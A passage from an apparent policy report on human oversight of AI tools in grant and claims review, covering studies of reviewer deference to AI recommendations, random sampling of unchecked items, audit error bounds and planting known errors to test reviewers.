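Part of the rise could be genuine. The original experts were writing for a live competition and often disagreed with each other. The later reviewers went through the applications again specifically to assess each criterion, so their scores may have been more reliable, which would raise the agreement with SAGE's scores.

But another result suggests that seeing the drafts mattered a good deal. The researchers also compared the second-round scores with those of a simpler system that used one prompt per criterion. It reached 0.33, and they treat the gap between that and SAGE's 0.58 as support for SAGE's detailed checklist. However, the reviewers had read SAGE's drafts before scoring, but not the simpler system's. The simpler system's 0.33 is close to the 0.29 that SAGE reached with experts who had never seen a draft. A fairer test would compare both systems with the original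 experts' scores, which the researchers already have.

Varapaev and colleagues acknowledge that the second round "may include an exposure effect". They propose a larger trial that would give reviewers access to SAGE at random.

A language model also extracted 1,584 statements from SAGE's comments, about 45 per application, and compared them with the second-round reviewers' comments. The reviewers' comments confirmed 51.2% of the statements, disputed 18.6% and did not address 30.2%.

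Reviewers disputed about eight statements per application, which is good evidence that they were not just signing the drafts. The confirmed statements are harder to interpret, because a statement would count as confirmed whether the reviewer found the same figure in the budget or only repeated the draft in other words. The researchers sensibly do not count silence as agreement, so about 14 statements per application might be right, wrong or unread. Checking 100 of these against the applications would take a few days and would be a better measure of the drafts' quality than either kappa.

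### Recommendations with and without reasons

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that funds social ventures, rejects about half of its applications at a first screening. In 2024 it let researchers from Harvard Business School and elsewhere randomise what its screeners saw. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

The 228 screeners included 72 people connected with MIT Solve, such as staff and judges, and 156 students and recent graduates. They screened 48 real applications to a challenge on health equity. Each person worked under two of three conditions, in random order. Screeners in the first condition received no recommendation. Those in the second saw whether GPT-4 recommended passing or rejecting the application on each criterion, and those in the third also saw its written reasons. Everyone could read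 the full application, and a timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each one.

Screeners made the same decision as the AI 54% of the time when they could not see its recommendation, 73% when they could, and 75% when they also saw reasons. The reasons made little difference on average, but their effect is clearer when three mostly factual criteria, such as whether the venture has a prototype, are separated from two that depend on judgement, such as whether the application is good enough to deserve an outside expert's time. The next table gives the share of screeners who passed an application.

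| GPT-4's recommendation | Screener did not see it | Screener saw it | Screener saw it with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 41% | 18% | 21% |
| Reject on a matter of judgement | 76% | 56% | 45% |

In the lower two rows, a screener who could see the recommendation and passed the application was overruling the AI. The AI's reasons cut overruling from 56% to 45% on matters of judgement but made no detectable difference on factual criteria. The reasons therefore had the most effect on the applications where unaided screeners disagreed with GPT-4 most.

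The 72 people connected with MIT Solve responded much like the students, so experience offered little protection. In Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver's Seat?*, Léonard Boussioux, one of the researchers, says that experts examined the AI's suggestions more critically but usually ended up agreeing with them, and that the AI did not speed up the process. He adds that, with AI, people who knew nothing about the subject could evaluate proposals as effectively as experts. *The Future of Grant-Making*, MIT Solve's own account by Wagh and Hanna, similarly reports that inexperienced reviewers became more consistent. This evidence has the same weakness as the Portuguese similarity scores, because two groups that follow the same recommendation will also agree with each other.

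Lane and colleagues therefore compared the screeners' decisions with ratings from outside judges. Screeners who saw only the AI's recommendation chose better applications than those who saw none, and adding reasons brought no further improvement. Accounts of the study differ on whether screeners who saw reasons did better than those who saw no recommendation. They did, according to *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a version based on 3,002 decisions. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a more recent version in which only recommendations without reasons helped, and reasons led screeners to reject more ideas that an independent expert panel would have advanced.

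An agency that hid all recommendations to protect its reviewers' independence might therefore make worse decisions. Showing reviewers the written reasons is harder to justify, because GPT-4 produces them like any other text and they may not describe how it arrived at the recommendation. According to the researchers Wright quotes, screeners read this persuasive text instead of checking the application themselves.

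Some screeners did check. Lane and colleagues tracked mouse clicks in three of the four sessions and found that screeners who had seen reasons were more likely to overrule a rejection on a factual criterion if they clicked more. Checking more closely may have changed their minds, or they may have disagreed from the start and looked for support.

The experiment probably overstates how much an ordinary grant reviewer would defer, because few programmes limit reviewers to two and a half minutes per application. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a stronger one would presumably give fewer bad recommendations but more convincing reasons. Every screener could open an AI-written summary, so even the comparison group had some access to AI.

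The problem also occurs outside grants and among people with expertise. In August 2026, *Nature Medicine* published an experiment in which primary care doctors and laypeople assessed medical images with AI help. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that explanations did more harm than good in some situations. Harvard SEAS describes earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues, which found that people accept an AI's wrong suggestions even when they could have made the right decision alone.

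### Adjudicators who did edit the drafts

A trial in Colorado is more reassuring, and its design is close to the comparison IExp needs. Magesh and colleagues had eight adjudicators write follow-up questions for past unemployment claims, using the AI tool in alternate weeks. Six members of the state's quality assurance team and senior management then compared pairs of questionnaires without knowing whether a person, the AI or both had written them.

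The adjudicators sent the AI's draft unchanged only 22% of the time and discarded it entirely 1% of the time, so they usually edited it. The blind raters clearly preferred the edited questionnaires to the AI's drafts, which means that the edits improved the questionnaires and didn't just reword them. Similarity scores alone could not have shown this improvement.

The edits also used up the time the tool was supposed to save. Adjudicators were four seconds faster on average with the tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The raters saw no overall difference in quality between questionnaires written with and without it. All eight adjudicators still called the tool useful.

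In the trial, the tool did make the work somewhat more uniform in a way an agency would want, by improving the weaker questionnaires. This evidence comes from only two adjudicators, who said the tool often helped them find topics they would have missed. Blind raters judged their questionnaires worse than their colleagues' when they worked without the tool, but found no such gap when they used it.

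The Colorado adjudicators may have been more careful than the MIT Solve screeners because they had no countdown or backlog, were fairly experienced, and had been chosen with their managers' help. The task may also have mattered, since editing a list of questions requires reading each one, while a screener can accept a recommended rejection with a click.

### Turning approval into verification

Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an effective overseer needs enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An IExp reviewer who can rewrite a summary but has no time to open the application has the power but lacks the information. In the Medicare pilot, a clinician whose employer earns money from refusals may have both the power and the information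 but still have a reason not to check carefully.

These conditions come from a conceptual argument, not an experiment, but they can help explain why a check is failing. An agency can grant power and access in a written procedure, but it has much less control over whether someone stays alert after 40 correct drafts in a row. It therefore helps to design the work so that checking is easy and skipping a check is noticeable.

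The most direct change is to have reviewers score an application before they see the draft. They can change the score afterwards, and the agency keeps both versions. If a reviewer moves from 2 to 4 after reading the model's reasons, a colleague can see the change and ask why. The first scores also give the agency an independent measure of agreement, which both IExp and SAGE's second round lack.

The case for this rule is good but indirect. Several MIT Solve screeners asked for it in interviews after the experiment, and reviewers at the "la Caixa" Foundation said that knowing the models' verdict made it hard to read a proposal neutrally, but no one in either project tested the rule. It also takes a lot of time if the reviewer has to read all 50 pages first. A reasonable compromise is for the reviewer to score only the criteria that depend most on judgement before opening the draft, since written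 reasons had the most influence there, and to start from the draft on the rest.

For factual statements, the reviewer needs a quick way to reach the evidence. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which people did a reading comprehension task with an AI that gave a summary and an explanation. Examining the explanation was as hard as doing the task, and people accepted the AI's answer. A reviewer who has to find one sentence about a partner organisation somewhere in 50 pages faces much the same problem. If each statement in the draft links to the passage it came from, checking it is far easier than doing the assessment from scratch.

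SAGE stores evidence with each judgement for this purpose. When its developers read the reviewers' disputed comments, they found that the model sometimes used evidence about the budget or the team to support a judgement on a different criterion, and sometimes gave an applicant's intentions more credit than the documents justified. The reviewer therefore has to check both that the cited passage exists and that it supports the statement.

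Links also don't help a reviewer notice facts that the draft omits, such as the sunglasses company's clients. SAGE's developers found cases where the model never received a relevant attachment. A reviewer can partly guard against omissions by opening one or two sections or attachments that the draft does not cite.

Figures need a separate check because a paragraph that reads sensibly can contain a wrong calculation. Marques and colleagues include a sample analysis of a company that wants to invest €200,000 and expects its international turnover to grow by about €200,000. The analysis concludes that the project offers clear added value because the expected gains exceed the investment, but by its own figures the two are about equal. Turnover is also not profit, so even a €300,000 increase in sales might not repay the investment.

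Software can do most of the arithmetic in seconds, and IExp already calculates its revenue paragraph by rule. Varapaev and colleagues recommend similar automatic checks on budgets and participant numbers. These checks take almost none of the reviewer's time, but they can confirm that a subtraction is correct without detecting that it used the wrong figure, so the reviewer still has to decide whether the comparison makes sense.

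Many systems require reviewers to explain themselves only when they overrule the model, which makes agreeing quicker. Reviewers should also have to record a reason for agreeing, and that reason should point to something in the application, such as "the letter on page 41 confirms the partner's contribution". MIT Solve's screeners had to name a criterion whenever they rejected an application, but this did not make it harder to follow the AI, because its recommendation had already named one.

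None of these experiments tested whether recording reasons makes reviewers more accurate. Some reviewers will paste in a sentence from the draft, especially if the agency demands long explanations. Recorded reasons more certainly help anyone who reads the file later. If reviewers had written a short reason next to each score, SAGE's developers would have known more about the 30% of statements on which reviewers were silent.

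### Time and authority to refuse

Reviewers can check a draft for errors and still save time overall, but the saving may be small. IExp's reviewers estimated that the tool could speed up their work by up to 30%. Suppose an application that used to take five hours now takes 90 minutes less, not counting the time for the checks above. Suppose also that the draft is about as long as SAGE's, with 45 statements and six scores. The times below are invented.

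| Check | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Score two criteria before opening the draft | 20 |
| Follow the links for 45 statements, at 30 seconds each | 23 |
| Look at the figures and what they compare | 5 |
| Write one reason for each of six scores | 6 |
| Total | 54 |

The reviewer would still save 36 of the 90 minutes. Without links, finding each passage might take three minutes, so checking the 45 statements would take 135 minutes and the reviewer would finish later than without the tool. Most reviewers would stop checking if they had to do it this way. An agency that cannot provide links should ask for a much shorter draft, or have reviewers verify only the statements that could change the score.

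The reviewer can do any of this only if the manager allows time for it. If the manager sees a 90-minute saving and raises the daily target to match, the reviewer loses all 54 minutes of checking time. Undark's *Are We Offloading Critical Thinking to Chatbots?* (2025) describes a survey in which workers with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking. One worker said they used AI to save time and had little left to think about the result. Confidence may not have caused the difference, but the time pressure that worker described is probably common in offices with a backlog.

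Better models make this harder to manage. Suppose a reviewer spends eight minutes verifying each item. If the model is wrong on 4% of items, the reviewer will find an error about every three hours and 20 minutes. If it is wrong on only 0.4%, the reviewer will work for more than 33 hours between errors. Research described by Knowledge at Wharton finds that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. Some organisations might then rationally prefer a less reliable model that keeps people engaged, or drop the check and accept occasional failures. Drawing on Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's field experiment with recruiters, HBS AI Institute similarly warns that people and AI together may not perform better just because the AI does.

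To keep reviewers attentive, a public funder could give each person fewer items to verify and concentrate on those where an error would matter most. It could also plant errors in the queue so that reviewers have something to find. It shouldn't choose a worse model for this purpose.

Reviewers also need the authority to reject a draft without asking permission. The consultants' design for Michigan's fraud system would have denied examiners this authority. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that people gradually lose the ability to detect errors when questioning a system causes them more trouble than it seems to be worth. A funder can reduce that trouble by letting reviewers discard the draft and start the assessment again, and by not counting the extra hours against them. Reviewers should also be able to refuse to sign when the evidence is missing or they have had no time to read it.

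## Sampling the items that no one checked

Careful reviewers can correct the drafts and flagged items they receive, but the agency learns nothing from their work about the unflagged items. If the model accepts a wrong amount and nobody opens the invoice, the agency's records will show a correct payment. To find out how often this happens, the agency has to pick unflagged items at random and have someone check them fully without seeing the model's output.

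Many errors can lie outside the cases that staff choose to examine, as HMRC, the UK tax authority, found with its tax relief for companies that do research and development. HMRC sorts all claims by risk but can examine only a limited number in detail, so it also began inspecting a random sample of claims from small and medium-sized companies. Its estimate of error and fraud in 2020–21 rose from £336 million (3.6%) to £1.13 billion (16.7%), according to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. Around half of the claims were at least partly non-compliant. The Chartered Institute of Taxation's *Action on R&D error and fraud vital* (2023) also attributes the higher figure to the random enquiries.

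Only HMRC's way of measuring that year's claims had changed. *Improper Payments*, published by the US Government Accountability Office in April 2026, reports that a revised method also raised the US housing department (HUD)'s estimate of improper payments in one group of rental programmes from about 0.3% to 26.4% in a year. These estimates include payments with too little documentation to judge, so not all of that money was necessarily misspent. An agency that starts sampling its unflagged items should expect its known error rate to rise, and shouldn't treat the rise as a failure by the staff who did the sampling.

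### How to draw and check the sample

The European Commission's *Guidance on sampling methods for audit authorities* (2017) sets out six steps for testing whether a control works. With some changes, an agency can use them to test a model:

1. Define the pool. List every item that the model let through in a given period, under one version of the model, its instructions and the programme's rules.
2. Draw items at random, using software. Staff should not choose the items or swap out awkward ones.
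3. Check them blind. The checker gets the form and the documents, but not the model's values, labels or comments, and writes down the right answer.
4. Settle disagreements. A second person compares the two answers with the documents, without knowing which answer came from the model.
5. Estimate the error rate and its upper limit.
6. Act on the result, using limits set before the draw.

In the case of the homeowner who included VAT in the claim, the second person would confirm that the model was wrong. In other cases the checker will have made the mistake, so counting every disagreement as a model error would overstate how often the model is wrong.

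The checker should also not know that an item comes from the unflagged pool, because knowing this would reveal that the model found nothing wrong with it. The agency can hide this by mixing the sample with flagged items and removing the labels from both.

Sometimes nobody can tell who is right, for example because the invoice is illegible. *Transmittal of Appendix C to OMB Circular A-123* (Fairweather, 2021) requires US agencies to estimate such "unknown" payments separately. GAO put these payments at $14.3 billion in the 2025 financial year, or 8% of all estimated improper payments. An agency that counted illegible invoices as correct would underestimate its errors.

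Once the agency has confirmed an error, it should look for the cause and for other cases. After finding the VAT mistake, it could search for every claim in which the accepted amount equals the invoice total including VAT. It should still count the original error in its estimate, even if it looks like a one-off. The European Commission allows auditors to dismiss an error as a one-off only in very exceptional circumstances, since a random sample is supposed to represent everything outside it.

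### What the sample can show

If the model is wrong on 1% of unflagged items, the chance that 300 randomly drawn unflagged items are all correct is 0.99^300, or about 5%. An agency that checks 300 such items and finds no errors can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%.

By the same calculation, if a sample of n items contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. This rule works for samples of more than 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons, who may otherwise take a record of no complications to mean there is no risk.

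Each error in the sample raises the limit. With one error it is about 4.7/n. The next table applies the European Commission's published audit factors to a sample of 300 from a pool of 7,500.

| Errors found in 300 items | Factor to divide by n | Upper limit on the error rate | Upper limit on errors in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.0% | 75 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 1.6% | 119 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 2.1% | 158 |
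| 11 | 18.21 | 6.1% | 455 |

The size of the pool hardly matters, provided it is much larger than the sample. The Portuguese programme, with more than six million checklist items, could learn as much from a random sample of 300 as an agency with 7,500 items could from a sample of the same size. A large programme therefore needs to check only a tiny share of its items, while a funder with 100 proposals would have to check a much larger share.

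Sampling is also a poor way to prove that errors are extremely rare. To bring the upper limit on the error rate down to 0.1%, an agency would have to check 3,000 items and find no errors, which would take 400 hours at eight minutes per item.

These limits apply only where an item has a right answer. For grant scores, a funder can have two reviewers score the same proposals blind, then see whether the model disagrees with them more than they disagree with each other.

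### Telling good flags from poor ones

In the invented example of 10,000 items and 400 errors, reviewers spent 333 hours on the flagged items and nobody checked the other 7,500. A blind check of 300 of those at eight minutes each would take 40 hours, adding 12% to the review time.

| | Good flags | Poor flags |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all errors that are in flagged items | 90% | 30% |
| Errors left in unflagged items | 40 | 280 |
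| Error rate among unflagged items | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| Errors expected in a sample of 300 | about 2 | about 11 |
| Error rate among flagged items | 14.4% | 4.8% |

The sample is large enough to distinguish these two cases. With poor flags, the chance of finding two errors or fewer is about one in a thousand. The agency could also tell that the flags are poor because flagged items would be wrong only slightly more often than unflagged ones.

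It could then estimate the routing share. With good flags, two errors in the sample of 300 suggest about 50 in the pool. Flagged items contain another 360, after allowing for errors that reviewers miss, so the estimated routing share is 360 out of 410, or 88%. Even if the pool contained 158 errors, the upper limit, the share would be about 70%. With poor flags, 11 errors in the sample would give an estimate of about 30%.

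These figures assume that the checkers catch every error. If they saw the model's output and tended to approve it, catching only 30% of errors as in the earlier example, they would find about three errors instead of 11 in the case with poor flags. The calculated upper limit would then be 2.6%, below the true rate of 3.7%. Even checkers who did not see the output and caught 80% of errors would find nine, so an agency should treat the measured rate as a minimum.

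A sample corrects few errors directly. Its main value is that the agency learns whether it can leave the other 7,200 items alone.

### Many fields from few applications

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which is usually untrue for fields from the same application. A blurred scan can cause errors in the date, the tax number and the amount at once.

ReClaim's developers tested about 7,000 fields from 200 claims. Suppose the claims had been a random sample and the developers had found no missed errors. Dividing 3 by 7,000 would suggest that fewer than one field in 2,300 contained a missed error. But if errors tend to occur together, 35 fields from one claim provide much less evidence than 35 fields from different claims. In the extreme case, where a bad scan spoils every field in a claim, the 35 fields from that claim provide no more evidence than one field.

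The safe calculation uses the number of claims. Dividing 3 by 200 gives an upper limit of 1.5% for the share of claims with a missed error. In a programme with 80,000 claims, up to 1,200 could still have one.

Testing more fields from the same 200 claims would not lower this limit. Similarly, when auditors check only some of the invoices in each project, the European Commission has them estimate the project's error from those invoices, then calculate the uncertainty from the sample of projects.

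An agency that wants 300 independent items should take them from 300 different applications. Opening the file and finding the right document take much of the time, so the checker may as well look at several fields while the document is open. The agency should then report the share of applications with at least one error.

### Sampling by money, type and refusals

A simple random draw gives a €50 payment the same chance of selection as a €50,000 payment. Public auditors often use monetary unit sampling instead, which gives every euro the same chance.

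Suppose the unflagged payments total €6 million and the agency wants about 300 selections. It puts the payments in a random order and numbers every euro from one to six million. It picks a random euro from the first 20,000 and every 20,000th euro after that, then checks the payments those euros belong to. A payment of €2,000 has a 10% chance of selection, and one of €20,000 or more is certain to be selected.

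Suppose the sample includes two homeowners who each received €1,045.50 instead of the correct €850. Each overpayment is 18.7% of the payment. Each selection represents €20,000, so the estimated overpayment in the pool is 2 × 18.7% × €20,000, or about €7,500.

The upper limit is much higher. The European Commission's most cautious formula gives about €72,000 at 95% confidence, or 1.2% of the €6 million. Of that, €60,000 allows for errors that the sample could have missed altogether. This allowance is three times the €20,000 sampling interval, for the same reason that a sample of n items with no errors gives an upper limit of 3/n for the error rate.

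This method works well for overpayments but poorly for refusals, because a refused claim has no euros to select, however large the request was. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023), which sets out the EU's current rules for auditing its regional and social funds, limits the main error rate to items with a positive value. An agency needs a separate sample of refusals, including claims that lapsed because a homeowner didn't answer a letter. It should draw this sample even if an official confirmed each refusal, because the official may have seen the model's reasons first. The agency could give larger requests a higher chance of selection.

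The agency may also want to sample some types of case more heavily. If a rare type of claim makes up 150 of the 7,500 unflagged items, a simple random sample of 300 would include only about six of them. The agency could instead take 30 of the rare claims and 270 of the rest. Suppose it finds three errors in the 30 and two in the 270. Scaling each group up to its real size gives about 15 errors among the rare claims and 54 among the others, or 0.9% of the pool. Dividing the five errors by 300 would give 1.7%, which is too high because the sample deliberately overrepresents the rare type.

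The EU rules require at least 30 items in a statistical sample and at least three in each group that auditors sample. Three items are enough to include a group in the total but not to judge it separately. Even if all three are correct, the error rate in that group could be as high as 63%.

Experienced staff will also have suspicions worth following up, perhaps about one installer or a new type of invoice. But the agency should keep the results of these checks separate from the random sample, as the European Commission tells auditors to do. Otherwise, a reviewer who is good at finding errors would make the whole pool look worse than it is.

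### Checking more after a change

An agency knows least about its flags at launch, so it should sample most heavily then. EU auditors generally start a programme at 90% confidence and can go as low as 60% once they have evidence that its controls work well. For an upper limit of 1% with no errors found, moving from 90% to 60% would reduce the sample from 230 items to 92, and the checking time from 31 hours to 12. However, a system with a true error rate of 1% would then pass the test about 40% of the time. That may be acceptable if earlier samples and other audits also show that the system works, but not if the sample is the only evidence.

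The agency should return to the higher sampling rate after any change to the model, its instructions, the application form or the programme's rules, because earlier results describe a system it no longer uses. In Yorke's experiment, for instance, a new instruction left almost nothing in the queue for human review. The rules that Fairweather issued likewise require US agencies to consider updating their sampling plans after significant changes in law, funding, structure or guidance.

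The agency should do all the extra checks in the first few days, before it pays most of the claims. If it spreads 300 checks over ten weeks, it checks only 30 items a week. If a change raises the error rate among unflagged items from 0.5% to 3.7%, there is still about a one-in-three chance that the first week's sample will contain no errors.

Canada's immigration department (IRCC) does something close to this for a tool that approves the eligibility of routine work permit applications. According to its *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, the department planned to select random applications twice a week for staff to assess fully by hand, partly to stop officers from relying too much on the tool. It also planned weekly quality reports, which could become less frequent after three months if the results were good. IRCC (2023) also says it monitors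 whether officers reach the same positive eligibility decisions as its rule-based triage tools.

The work permit tool applies fixed rules and contains no language model, but the same sampling routine would suit a tool that does. An agency using a language model has more reason to keep sampling, because a supplier's update can change the output without anyone at the agency changing the system. IRCC's summary of the review gives neither the sample size nor an error rate at which the department would switch the tool off. An agency copying the routine should decide on both.

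Checks before payment also avoid the delay HMRC faces in learning its rate of error and fraud. HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* warns of long lags while companies file claims and staff process and check them. BDO's *Is HMRC's progress in tackling fraud and error in R&D claims* reports that the rate fell to 5.9% in 2024–25. This is a large improvement, but HMRC had to wait years to learn how high the rate had been in 2020–21.

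### Deciding when to stop automatic passing

An agency should decide how many errors it will accept before it sees the sample. If it waits, managers with a backlog will be tempted to justify a 3% error rate. The CFO Council, a body of US government finance chiefs, similarly wants programme leaders to decide how much payment risk they will accept.

Public audit practice provides some starting points. European Commission guidance sets the maximum tolerable error at 2% of spending. In the United States, a programme whose estimated improper payments exceed $100 million, or exceed both $10 million and 1.5% of its spending, must keep publishing an estimate every year. Crossing that threshold does not stop the payments, and GAO lists 19 programmes with estimated rates of at least 10%. Stopping a whole benefit would harm the people who depend on it. An agency can be stricter with a model, because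 it can go back to having people check the claims and keep paying them.

With a limit of 2% and a sample of 300 unflagged items, the rule could look like this.

| Errors found | Estimated rate | Upper limit | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.3% or less | 1.6% or less | Continues automatic passing |
| 2 to 6 | 0.7% to 2.0% | 2.1% to 3.9% | Checks another 300 items |
| 7 or more | 2.3% or more | 4.4% or more | Stops automatic passing |

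In the invented example, poor flags would trigger a stop about 93% of the time. Good flags would almost never trigger one, but they would lead to a second round of checks nearly half the time. After 600 items, the agency could continue if it had found no more than six errors in total, which gives an upper limit on the error rate of just under 2%. Good flags would pass in one round or the other about 96% of the time. The checks would take 40 hours for one round or 80 for two.

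The agency should also fix the number of rounds. If it kept drawing samples until it got a good result, even poor flags could eventually pass by luck. If the second round is still inconclusive, the agency should treat the result as a failure.

A stop can be limited to some types of claim. If six of seven errors involve solar panels, the agency can immediately send all solar claims to reviewers and take a larger sample from the other types to see whether they are safe. Some errors, such as a payment to an account that doesn't belong to the applicant, may justify a stop after a single case.

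The agency also has to plan who will do the extra checking. Verifying all 7,500 unflagged items would take 1,000 hours, three times what the reviewers already spend. An agency without those hours would have to delay payments or ignore its own limit. It could reduce this risk by introducing automatic passing one claim type at a time, so that its reviewers could resume checking any one type. After fixing the problem, it should draw a fresh sample from the corrected system before letting items through unchecked again.

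## Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

An agency can check a random sample of unflagged items to estimate how many errors never reach its reviewers. It also needs to know how many of the errors that do reach them they catch. Most agencies can easily count how often reviewers overrule the model, but they can learn little from that count alone.

### Why the overrule rate is not enough

In the invented example with good flags, 360 of the 2,500 flagged items are wrong. Reviewers who catch 30% of those errors overrule the model on 108 items, or 4.3%. If the model had made only 135 errors, reviewers who catch 80% of them would also overrule it on 108 items. As with unedited drafts, a manager who sees a 4.3% override rate can't tell whether the model is good or the reviewers are inattentive.

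Reviewers may also notice an error and let it stand. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but heavy workloads, poor training and pressure from the organisation often stopped them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*.

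A high overrule rate is just as hard to interpret, because reviewers may be replacing correct outputs with their own mistakes. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* quotes the Dutch data protection authority, which suggests tracking the rate as "a starting point for further investigation". That seems right. If the rate falls from 12% to 4% in a month, for example, someone should find out why.

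### Three tests of reviewers

An agency can plant known errors in the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Because it knows the right answers in advance, it can measure the reviewers separately from the model. The main weakness is that planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

A blind second review estimates what share of real errors reviewers catch. A second person checks a random sample of flagged items that colleagues have already reviewed, without seeing the model's output or the colleagues' decisions. Suppose about 43 of 300 sampled items are wrong and the second person finds 35 of them. If the first reviewers corrected 28 of those 35, their detection rate is about 80%. If they corrected only 10 or 11, it is about 30%.

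This takes 40 hours at eight minutes per item. It also overestimates detection if both reviewers tend to overlook the same errors. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite earlier laboratory work in which, when one person missed a target in an image, a second person tended to miss it too.

An agency can also hide the model's output from reviewers on a random sample of cases, say 250 of the 2,500 flagged items. If the output is wrong on about 14% of these items, accurate reviewers will disagree with it about that often. If reviewers who can see the output overrule it on only 4% of items, they are probably accepting errors they would have avoided alone. With 250 items, a gap of ten percentage points is too large to be due to chance.

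As with IExp's summaries, the agency can also compare the two groups' mistakes and review times to see whether the model is worth having. If each item takes four minutes longer to review without the model, the 250 items add about 17 hours.

For grant applications, a funder can plant errors in a draft to test whether reviewers catch factual mistakes, but this method doesn't work for scores. Instead, the funder can check whether reviewers who see the model's score give scores closer to it than reviewers who don't.

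### How to plant an error

ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option for testing reviewers. In a funding agency, the test could work like this:

1. Copy real cases. Choose closed cases whose right answers two people have confirmed. Give each copy a new reference number, recent dates and different personal details.
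2. Insert one fault into the model's output for each copy, and record its kind and severity. In a claim, the output could accept €1,230 where the invoice supports only €1,000. In a drafted assessment, it could name a partner that the application never mentions, or omit a serious weakness.
3. Add some unaltered copies. These measure false alarms, meaning correct outputs that a reviewer rejects. Without them, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect result.
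4. Mix the copies into the ordinary queue at random, with the usual deadlines.
5. Record the results. Count a detection only if the reviewer identifies the planted fault. Rejecting the claim because of a blurred photograph does not count.
6. Remove every copy before any decision. The software should block payments and letters for these cases, and someone outside the review team should keep the list.

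The agency should try the last step with a few copies before starting. In a grant competition, a copy left in the ranked list could keep a real applicant from getting a grant. The agency also needs to keep copies out of published statistics and any data used to retrain the model.

The reviewer must have a fair chance of finding the fault. If the invoice gives no sign that €1,230 includes VAT, a miss doesn't show how carefully the reviewer worked.

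### Which faults to plant

The best faults are copies of mistakes the model has made, such as the VAT error. A funder that has only just started using drafts may not have a collection of these, but it could borrow from *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, in which Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) altered six real computer science proposals, or the calls they answered, in 42 controlled ways. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, review the results. Three other models judged whether each review had identified the fault.

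| Type of fault | Example of an alteration | Share of this type identified | Similar fault to plant in a draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the call | Add a cross-disciplinary requirement to the call | 41% | Say that the project meets a requirement it ignores |
| Funding | Cut a person's working time from 40% to 1% with the total budget unchanged | 29% | Give the wrong amount for equipment |
| Timeline | Squeeze tasks into an unrealistic period | 21% | Give the wrong end date |
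| Impact | Replace the groups that would benefit with irrelevant ones | 14% | Invent a partner organisation |
| Team | Delete the evidence of a researcher's key skill | 8% | Credit the team with a skill it lacks |
| Clarity | Change "1,250 participants" to "many participants" | 6% | Omit that the methods give no sample size |

The reviews identified about one fault in five. None mentioned changes to abbreviations or the removal of linking phrases such as "in light of these findings". Thorne and colleagues suggest that the model infers the meaning of unclear passages and so doesn't flag them. Human reviewers commented on clarity more often. In the researchers' collection of review comments, 144 of the 302 from people (48%) concerned clarity in a broad sense, which includes methods and novelty, compared with 54 of the 198 from models (27%).

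The 41% for fit with the call may be too high. The researchers made those changes in the funder's documents, and the model may have learned in training what such documents usually contain.

The model's detection score also depended on how it reviewed the proposal. It scored 29% when it reviewed one group of sections at a time, compared with 17% when it read the whole proposal at once. A "council" of five simulated reviewers with different priorities, such as costs or ethics, also scored 17%, even though it processed more than seven times as much text as the single reading.

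The proposals came from one university, and a leading current model would probably find more of the faults. Thorne and colleagues did not test people on the altered proposals, so the percentages can't serve as a benchmark for human reviewers, but they do suggest where reviewers can expect the least help from a model. A funder should therefore plant plenty of omissions and vague methods, not just wrong amounts, which are easier to invent and score.

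### Fifty planted errors

In the invented example, adding 50 planted errors to the 2,500 flagged items increases the reviewers' load by 2%, or six hours and 40 minutes. Fifty unaltered copies would add another 2%. Preparing the planted errors could take longer than reviewing them. At half an hour each, preparation would take 25 hours, though the agency could reduce this by giving the same case to several reviewers.

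The next table shows the residual error rate, e(1 − rd), for two possible results, assuming the model is wrong on 4% of all 10,000 items.

| Planted errors caught | Detection rate (95% interval) | Errors left with good flags (r = 0.9) | Errors left with poor flags (r = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 50 | 80% (67% to 89%) | 112 | 304 |
| 15 of 50 | 30% (19% to 44%) | 292 | 364 |

With good flags, the residual error rate is 4% × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 1.12% if reviewers have a detection rate of 80%, and 4% × (1 − 0.9 × 0.3) = 2.92% if they have a rate of 30%. Because the detection rates are uncertain, the number of errors left could be from about 80 to 160 in the first case and from about 240 to 330 in the second. These ranges do not overlap, so fifty planted errors are enough to distinguish good reviewers from poor ones, but not to detect a fall from 80% to 70%.

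The second result would be a serious problem. Reviewers would spend eight minutes on each flagged item and catch 108 errors in 333 hours, while the people in the earlier example who simply approved all 10,000 items caught 120 in the same time.

Better reviewing also achieves less when the flags are poor. Raising reviewers' detection rate from 30% to 80% removes 180 errors when the flags are good but only 60 when they are poor, so an agency with weak reviewing and poor flags should probably fix the flags first.

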